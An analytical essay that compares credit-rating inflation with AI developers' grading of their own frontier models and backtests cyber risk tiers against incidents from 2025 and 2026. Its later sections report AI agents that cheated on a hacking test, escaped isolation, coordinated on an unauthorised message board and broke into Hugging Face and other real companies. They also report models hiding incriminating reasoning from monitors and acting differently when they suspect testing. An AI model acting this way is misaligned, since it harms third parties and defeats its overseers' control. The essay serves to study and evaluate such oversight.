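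Rating agencies used to charge investors rather than issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which makes it less likely that S&P had simply come to agree with Moody's about these companies.

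Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch (a single step, such as from A to A-) too high or too low. Each agency's ratings are right on average. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the better rating, that rating is too high three times out of four, and the average error is half a notch. With three agencies, it is too high seven times out of eight, and the average error is three quarters of a notch.

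This is called ratings shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, models when it is profitable. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond, so the issuer publishes all of them to reassure investors. Agencies disagree more about complicated securities, and once a security is complicated enough, the issuer profits more by hiding the worse ratings. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings inflation became a serious problem only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. In their model, more competition between agencies makes the bias worse.

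*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) added agencies that are willing to lie. In its model, an agency gets a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it likes the rating. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. The agency loses some of its reputation if an investment it praised defaults.

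Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults 50% of the time, and a good one never defaults. If the agency praises an investment despite a bad signal, the chance that a default exposes the lie is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Lying for a $1 million fee is then profitable if exposure would do less than $2.5 million of damage to the agency's reputation. If only 10% of bad investments default in a boom, the chance of exposure drops to 8%, and lying is profitable if the damage would be less than $12.5 million. Bolton and colleagues concluded that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in booms, and that two agencies can serve the market worse than one because issuers can shop between them.

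Making investors pay for ratings again might not solve the problem, because regulation can make investors want high grades too. American life insurers must hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, and in 2017 their regulators proposed tying capital requirements more closely to ratings. Insurers then bought many more bonds with private ratings, which only the paying party sees. By 2025 they held $478 billion of these bonds, ten times as much as before. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings most. Between 2020 and 2025, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable bonds with the same public grade. For investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to ratings being inflated by about three notches.

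### Adjustments and competition before the financial crisis

The best-known case of rating inflation involves collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, divided into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top one usually had a AAA rating. A larger AAA tranche made the CDO more valuable to its creator.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major rating agencies. The agency had a model that calculated how much of each CDO deserved a AAA rating. Results from Griffin and Tang's own simple simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. But the correlation between the model's result and the share that actually received AAA was only 0.49, because the agency had adjusted the model's results.

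| | AAA share from the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the lowest model result | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth of CDOs with the highest model result | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The adjustments were upward in 84% of cases and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. An adjustment can be legitimate if an analyst knows something the model leaves out, but neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor extra protection such as insurance explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. Before April 2007, more than 90% of AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the adjustments and the loose standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

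The agencies could blame their poor ratings of CDOs on the difficulty of rating something new and complicated. But *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found signs that their ratings of corporate bonds, which were neither, also got worse. Fitch's share of the ratings in a typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where it grew faster, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

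The weakness of this study is that Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts, and found that these predictions were just as accurate in industries where Fitch had a large market share. They suggest that the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected competition to reduce their future profits.

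### What the reforms achieved

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made American rating agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings and made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to punish them. Agencies must also publish performance statistics and rating histories, which outsiders can use for backtests. Another rule requires an agency to use each rating symbol consistently across different kinds of debt. According to GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk*, the SEC first applied that rule when it fined Moody's $1 million.

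Heavier liability seems to have made agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act, up to 2012. After the act, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade were 19% higher, all else being equal. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which cut a company's share price by an average of 2.5% before the act and 1.2% after it.

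The same study found that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high after the act. The researchers counted every bond rated below investment grade that didn't default within a year as a false warning. By that standard, most such ratings are false warnings even when agencies do their job well, since about 97% of companies rated B don't default in an average year. The weaker market reactions are better evidence than this figure that the ratings had become less informative.

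Favouritism towards paying clients may have survived as well. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. If agencies cared only about credit risk, the cost of the next downgrade shouldn't have affected their decisions.

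The rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would be more costly. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 25%. The agencies were also slower to make the costly downgrades they did make. The pattern persisted among firms hurt by a collapse in commodity prices, which everybody could see, so borrowers hiding their problems probably doesn't explain it. It remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and the large settlements that S&P and Moody's reached with the US government made no measurable difference.

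These two studies are compatible, because an agency can become stricter with borrowers in general while still being more lenient with the clients a downgrade would cost the most.

### Why a developer might grade too low, or too high

An AI developer grades its own models, so it doesn't need to shop for a lenient agency. Its position is closest to that of a rating agency deciding whether to issue a downgrade that would raise a client's interest rate, except that the developer bears the consequences itself. Moving a model up a tier can mean paying for better security, turning away customers or delaying a release.

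Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in its own policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company replaced the old version partly because reaching a higher threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This is evidence that Anthropic had a motive to grade leniently, but not that it did. In fact, it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it.

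Anthropic may have been able to take a precautionary approach to ASL-3 because it found that it could meet that standard alone and at a reasonable cost. It warned that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without help from others, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". If so, we should expect leniency mainly at thresholds that would stop a company from doing business. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical is a counterexample, because that rating interrupted internal work and delayed the release.

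The risk to its reputation may not do much to deter a developer from rating a model's risk too low. Suppose the low rating would save the developer $50 million in safeguards, with a 1% chance that somebody later traces a severe incident to that decision. The developer would gain on average unless the scandal cost it more than $5 billion. The chance of exposure is probably small for rare harms, particularly if a new model replaces the old one within months.

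Other incentives push tiers up. A developer that rates a dangerous model too low could face lawsuits and public anger after a disaster, while rating a harmless model High wastes money and annoys customers. Dodd-Frank's effect on bond ratings suggests that heavier liability for understating risk would make ratings more cautious and less informative. Developers could also rate models higher for publicity, because a model described as dangerous sounds powerful and may attract investors and customers who want the most capable system. This motive is hard to distinguish from honest caution because both produce the same rating.

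California's SB 53 creates a different incentive by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A company can reduce its risk of a fine, without changing any model's tier, by promising less in its framework.

### Lenient marking and easier exams

AI developers can grade a model leniently on a fixed scale or change the scale, just as a teacher can raise a class's results by marking generously or setting an easier exam. They can also weaken the safeguards that a tier requires without changing the grade or the scale.

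| What changes | Example | Sign of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | A model meets the description of High but stays below it | Assessors using the same text would choose a higher tier |
| The scale | The developer rewrites or deletes a threshold | The same model gets different tiers under the old and new texts |
| The safeguards | High requires less protection than before | The tier stays the same but residual risk rises |

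The CDO agency changed its grades but kept its published standard for AAA, which almost none of its AAA tranches met. The documented changes at AI companies are mostly to scales and safeguards, which are easier for outsiders to find because the companies publish them. A change of scale isn't always inflation. A developer may have learned that a threshold was in the wrong place, or may want a more detailed scale, as when Google DeepMind added levels for less severe harm in April 2026.

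In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved this risk to other policies, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. As a result, a model that became far better at manipulating people would no longer move up a tier, and there would be no persuasion grade to backtest. OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet certain conditions, and it didn't explain which conditions persuasion failed to meet. One could argue that the harm is neither sudden nor impossible to remedy, because propaganda usually works slowly and societies can recover from it.

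The same revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's less careful release, as long as they stay stricter than the rival's. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be stricter. Its model's tier would still be High, but four times as many attacks would get through. Allowing this might hardly change the total number of successful attacks, since attackers could use the rival's model anyway, but it would also let the next company point to OpenAI's lower standard.

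Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar clause in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. It allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, which the previous version did not. Google also made its research threshold vaguer. It had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of crossing the threshold, but the new text referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed many statements about what it *would* do to what it *may* do. Neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

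### From version 2.2 to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026, Anthropic justified the changes in version 3.0 of its framework mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all leading developers do. It argued that if it paused development to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

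Some of the changes removed parts of the scale. Version 3.0 dropped the lower research threshold, so a model that can replace an entry-level researcher but can't double the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but would not cross one now. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals, but they guess that Anthropic now considers catastrophic harm in these areas unlikely.

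Other changes affected what happens after a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and recast security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model as a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy started with strict safeguards, but a footnote that few readers seem to have noticed let Anthropic relax them if competitors did less. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

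Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

The change helps a backtest, because a company that no longer has to pause when it reports a high risk has less reason to hide one. Anthropic may grade more honestly in future than it would have before, but its grades may also be less useful for preventing harm. Loans like Disney's involve the same trade-off. If the interest rate no longer depended on the rating, agencies would have less reason to delay a downgrade, but the lender would lose the protection the link provided.

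### How a backtest would detect inflation

If a developer starts grading its models more leniently, incident rates should rise within its tiers. Suppose it has ten models, six with a yearly incident risk of 1%, two with 4%, and two with 12%. An honest grader puts the last four in the High tier, while a lenient one leaves the 4% models in the lower tier. Lenient grading therefore raises the average risk from 1% to 1.75% in the lower tier and from 8% to 12% in High.

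| | Honest grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 6 models, average risk 1% | 8 models, average risk 1.75% |
| High | 4 models, average risk 8% | 2 models, average risk 12% |
| All models | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Leniency raises the average risk in both tiers, even though no model has changed, because the lower tier gains two models riskier than the rest of it and High loses its two safest. (The overall risk would also rise if the two models lost safeguards they needed.) High still looks far more dangerous than the lower tier, so a test of ranking such as the Gini ratio could easily miss the problem.

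Incident rates can also rise because attackers have become more skilled. To separate the two explanations, the analyst should compare models that got the same tier in different years but were in use at the same time. In this invented example, all the incidents happened in 2027:

| Models in the lower tier | Agent runs in 2027 | Incidents in 2027 | Incidents per billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated in 2025 | 400 million | 4 | 10 |
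| Rated in 2027 | 600 million | 15 | 25 |

Both groups faced the same attackers, but the newer models had two and a half times as many incidents per run. Even if the two groups were equally dangerous, the newer group would have about a 7% chance of having at least 15 of the 19 incidents. The newer models might also be correctly graded but closer to the top of the tier because capabilities have improved, or customers might trust them with riskier tasks.

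Regrading avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on incidents. Suppose a developer rated twelve models High in 2025. In 2027, assessors who don't know the original ratings grade them again, first with the 2025 text and then with the 2027 text. They rate ten models High under the old text but only six under the new one. The new wording explains the drop from ten to six. The other two models were rated lower even under the original wording, so either the new assessors are more lenient or the evidence has changed.

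The assessors should start with the original test results, because better tools may have made an old model more capable than it was in 2025. They should also mark precautionary ratings separately. If later research ruled out a danger that the developer couldn't rule out at the time, a lower grade today doesn't mean standards have become more lenient.

Insurance regulators have tried something similar. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) looked at 109 securities that its own staff had graded and that later received private ratings. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, the private grades were 2.74 notches higher on average, with a gap of 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. The Royal Gazette reported that the NAIC retracted the comparison after the industry objected. The 109 securities may not have been typical, because an insurer has most to gain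 from a second opinion when the first grade was harsh. An AI regrading exercise should therefore include all of a developer's models, not just the ones that critics have complained about.

### Outside assessors

Most frameworks give outsiders little power to challenge a grade. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

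These scores measure what companies have written down, not whether their grades are right. A company with weak models can easily make impressive promises. G42, an Emirati company, scored 38% on governance, for instance, compared with 12% for Google DeepMind. The scoring also involves judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, got 0% for internal audit. Anthropic did well on external review, but its yearly review checked whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. All twelve companies got 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. A developer that can suppress an unwelcome report has the same advantage as an issuer that publishes only its best rating. For this reason, Bolton and colleagues recommended compulsory disclosure of every rating,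 along with payment before the agency reveals its opinion.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

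Both arrangements make it harder to suppress a bad result, though a delay could still matter a great deal if it pushes the report past the model's release. Comparing these assessors to bank examiners also overstates their independence, because examiners get their powers from the law, while the assessors got theirs from the companies they assess. An organisation that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish something very damaging, just as a rating agency may hesitate to downgrade a valuable client. METR works with both companies, so losing access to one wouldn't end its work, but it would be a serious loss.

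Assessors with this much access could measure leniency directly. Before each launch, they could record the tier they would choose, without knowing the developer's decision, and later publish both tiers. A single disagreement would mean little. But if there were ten disagreements and neither side was more lenient, the chance that the developer had chosen the lower tier in at least nine would be only about 1%. Such a split could also mean that the assessors were too strict, and incident counts would eventually help to settle which side was right.

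## The cyber tiers set against the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks are the only danger in the frontier frameworks with several recorded incidents, so they are best suited to a backtest on real cases. Nine events from 2025 and 2026 fit the definition chosen earlier, in which a model causes, or materially contributes to, harm or unauthorized access. One happened in ordinary commercial use, and the other eight while a developer or an outside organisation was testing a model.

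### Nine incidents and one known tier

| Incident | Model | Cyber tier at the time | Safeguards | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | None existed | On | Unknown |
| Break-ins at third parties, January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | None existed | Off | 1 run, in a set that Anthropic's first search missed |
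| Attack on a company, disclosed July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | None existed | Off | 4 of 141,006 runs |
| Malicious software published, disclosed July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | None existed | Off | 1 of the same 141,006 runs |
| Break-in at a company, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic research model | None existed | Off | 1 of the same 141,006 runs |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI research model | None announced | Off | About 95% of the agents involved |
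| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Reduced | About 5% of the agents involved |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, reported August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | None existed | Off | Unknown |
| Meta's incident, disclosed August 2026 | Model in development | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's incident, reported September 2026 | Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Hugging Face attack has two rows because two models took part.

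The espionage campaign, which state-sponsored attackers ran with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is the only case of deliberate misuse.

The Hugging Face attack began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. Trying to cheat on the test, agents got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1.4% of 50,000.

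OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude's task was to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's systems, and the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

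- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

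The remaining cases are less well documented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Indian Express (2026) reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

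The incident rate in Anthropic's cases depends heavily on the denominator. Six of the 141,006 runs led to an incident, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. The smaller denominator is better because it covers hacking tests in which Claude might have got online, but it leaves out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

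### Did the Hugging Face attack show Critical capability?

OpenAI had assessed Sol as High. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it gave no tier for the research model but called it "even more capable" than Sol. It later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model can't have had that rating in July. If the attack showed Critical capability, OpenAI had either put the research model in too low a tier or not rated it at all.

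The agents found and used unknown flaws, but only in a few systems, and the first description of Critical requires exploits for "many". The attack comes much closer to the second description, which is a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

| Part of the description | Evidence that the attack met it | Evidence that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goal only | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | The test did ask them to exploit other software |
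| End to end | In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrator access in several parts of the system | Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it |
| Novel strategy | OpenAI knows of no earlier unauthorized attack by a group of AI agents | Many of the steps resembled those of human attackers |
| Hardened target | OpenAI concluded that agents can attack "hardened production environments" | The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed online |

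The main dispute is over the word "hardened". A company with leaked credentials has a weakness that a perfectly defended one wouldn't, but most real companies have some weakness of that kind. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical even though the outside lab Irregular did not see it succeed against any fully hardened target. By that standard, there is a good case for giving the research model the same rating.

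It is harder to decide whether the capability belonged to the model or to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But OpenAI's tests of Astra's capability allowed it to use up to 64 helper agents, so teamwork doesn't rule out attributing a capability to the model. The attack involved about 700 agents, so a test with 64 may underestimate what the same model can do at that scale.

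The attack is good evidence that the research model, running in large numbers, had reached Critical or was very close to it. The evidence about Sol is much weaker. One Sol agent repeated a technique that other agents had worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face machine, but access controls stopped it from getting much further. What it did fits the High tier, which includes automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

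A backtest that followed S&P's rule of leaving out unrated companies would exclude the research model, which was the main cause of the attack. It should instead list unrated models in a separate group and report how many incidents they caused. At least four of the nine incidents involved a model or version that its developer had not released: OpenAI's research model, Anthropic's research model, the early version of Opus 4.6, and Meta's model in development. A developer that waits until just before release to rate its models will rate them too late to cover incidents like these.

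In a related incident on 19 July, OpenAI agents running a different unreleased model gained administrator access to parts of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports that this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, because the 19 July activity was separate and the model was not Astra. The table counts everything that OpenAI's agents did in July as one incident. Counting the 19 July activity separately would make the total ten.

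### Anthropic had no cyber tier to test

Six of the nine incidents involved Claude, but they cannot show that Anthropic chose the wrong cyber tier, because its framework had no cyber tiers. Before February 2026, its policy listed cyber operations only as an area under assessment, and neither version 3.0 nor the current version 3.4 has a cyber threshold.

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its grade for misalignment risk. It admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

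Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. It then reran the models from points in the original transcripts, editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

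An analyst recording causes in July would have attributed all three incidents then known to the test environment, but in September would have counted them against Anthropic's misalignment grade. An incident register should therefore date each finding about a cause and keep the earlier findings.

### Astra's rating, from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it as a Critical model in less than a month.

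| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity | Paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Essentially the same: Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
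| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released it |

Acting on the rating took substantial computing power and could interrupt work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI had already required this monitoring for some training runs and tests. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

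OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, so Astra's tier doesn't explain the whole delay.

This case is useful for a backtest mainly because the doubt was resolved. OpenAI first gave Astra its rating as a precaution, and 25 days later it had enough evidence to say that the model had reached the threshold. Most precautionary ratings are never confirmed. This one should count as correct, with the caveat that OpenAI both raised the doubt and settled it. An analyst should record both dates, because Astra's safeguards were a response to uncertainty on 7 August and to a demonstrated capability on 3 September.

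OpenAI released Astra two days after the final designation, but it had been strengthening and testing the safeguards for several weeks. A more serious concern is that future incidents may be harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI reports that in one set of tests, when told to change the style or content of their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). If Astra has fewer recorded incidents than Sol, some of the difference may come from incidents that nobody noticed.

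### No attempts by Astra, attempts in 56% of Sol's tests

OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would repeat something like the Hugging Face attack. It took some of the hardest tasks from the benchmark that the agents in that attack had been trying to cheat on. It then planted a second copy of each answer in the test infrastructure, where a model could get it only by attacking a system outside its task. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards. Sol attacked off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

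Lack of skill doesn't explain Astra's result. Reaching the planted answer was about as hard as solving some of the benchmark's easier problems, and Astra solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

The tiers describe a model's capabilities and this test measures its tendencies, so the result doesn't mean that OpenAI gave the two models the wrong tiers. It does mean, though, that a Critical model could cause fewer accidents than a High one. Anthropic found a similar difference in its own recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

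Astra's record of zero attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 1.3% success rate is a simple share of runs, there were at least 75 runs. With 75 independent runs and no attempts, the true attempt rate could still be as high as 3.9%. OpenAI didn't train Astra on copies of this test, but it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. On 9 September, it added a warning to Astra's system card that passing these tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

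UK AISI found such a setting by simulating difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulations when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real targets. It might also have behaved well in OpenAI's test because it suspected it was being tested.

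We can combine capability and tendency by multiplying a model's chance of success by the share of runs in which it attacks. As a rough measure of success, we can use OpenAI's test with 22 targets modelled on its internal systems. Sol broke one target and Astra broke ten.

| Model and test of tendency | Attempts | Success rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, OpenAI's test | 56% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
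| Astra, OpenAI's test | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Astra, UK AISI, internet not mentioned | 12% | 45% | 5.5% |
| Astra, UK AISI, internet more explicitly ruled out | 0.4% | 45% | 0.2% |

These products aren't real probabilities of a break-in, because the tests used different tasks and targets. But they show that Astra, whose success rate was ten times Sol's, would have to attack less than a tenth as often to be safer. It met that condition in OpenAI's test and when UK AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, but not when UK AISI left the question open. Whether Astra is safer than Sol may therefore depend on how carefully someone writes the instructions, and no tier takes that into account.

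### Would the production safeguards have prevented the attack?

OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its commercial products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Its technical report describes three findings:

- Filters for dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the models' high-risk responses as unsafe.
- With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding product, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls this result preliminary.
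- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. This result is preliminary too.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked Claude's actions. Its later tests gave more mixed results. One set of filters would have blocked all three incidents the company studied, and the filters for autonomous actions would have blocked two. A newer system that reviews a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning made such a persuasive case that its surroundings were simulated.

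OpenAI's findings are therefore evidence that its safeguards can recognise what the agents did, but they don't show that the safeguards would have prevented the attack. An agent that meets a block may try something else, and a recording of the original attack can't show what it would have tried. The research model was unusually persistent, and the agents shared their discoveries. If each of the 700 agents made one independent attempt, and the safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be less than one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, the safeguards could miss no more than about one attempt in 13,600.

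The filters also would have prevented the attack for a trivial reason. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI's production filters try to stop dangerous hacking tasks from reaching the model, so with the filters on there might have been no test to cheat on. But OpenAI turns them off in such tests to learn what its models can do without them. The finding is relevant to customers, who use the models with safeguards on, but it is little help in judging the risk of the next internal test.

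Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company and access to about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review. A more convincing test would have outsiders choose the version of the safeguards in advance and mix transcripts of the attack with transcripts of ordinary work, so that a filter that flags everything would fail because of its false alarms. The outsiders would also rerun the agents in a secure environment with the safeguards on, to see what the agents do after being blocked.

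A convincing result would support OpenAI's claim about residual risk in its products, but it wouldn't be a reason to remove the attack from the register. The attack would still be evidence about inherent risk, because it happened without the safeguards in those products.

### How far nine incidents can take a backtest

Only one row in the incident table has a known tier from an ordered scale. Suppose, using invented model counts, that OpenAI had 20 models in use on 1 July 2026, six rated High and 14 in a lower group, and that only Sol, one of the six, caused an incident. The Gini ratio would be a respectable 0.74, but a model picked at random would have a 30% chance of being rated High, so the result could easily be luck.

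The research model makes the score even less reliable:

| Treatment of the research model | Gini ratio |
|---|---|
| Left out because it had no rating | 0.74 |
| Placed in the lower group | 0.24 |
| Placed in Critical after the event | 0.87 |

The last option invalidates the backtest because it uses the incident to choose the tier. The other two are defensible but differ greatly.

Calibration is also hard to test. One of the six High models failed, a rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 64%. OpenAI never stated a probability to compare with this rate, and the interval is so wide that almost any figure would have fit.

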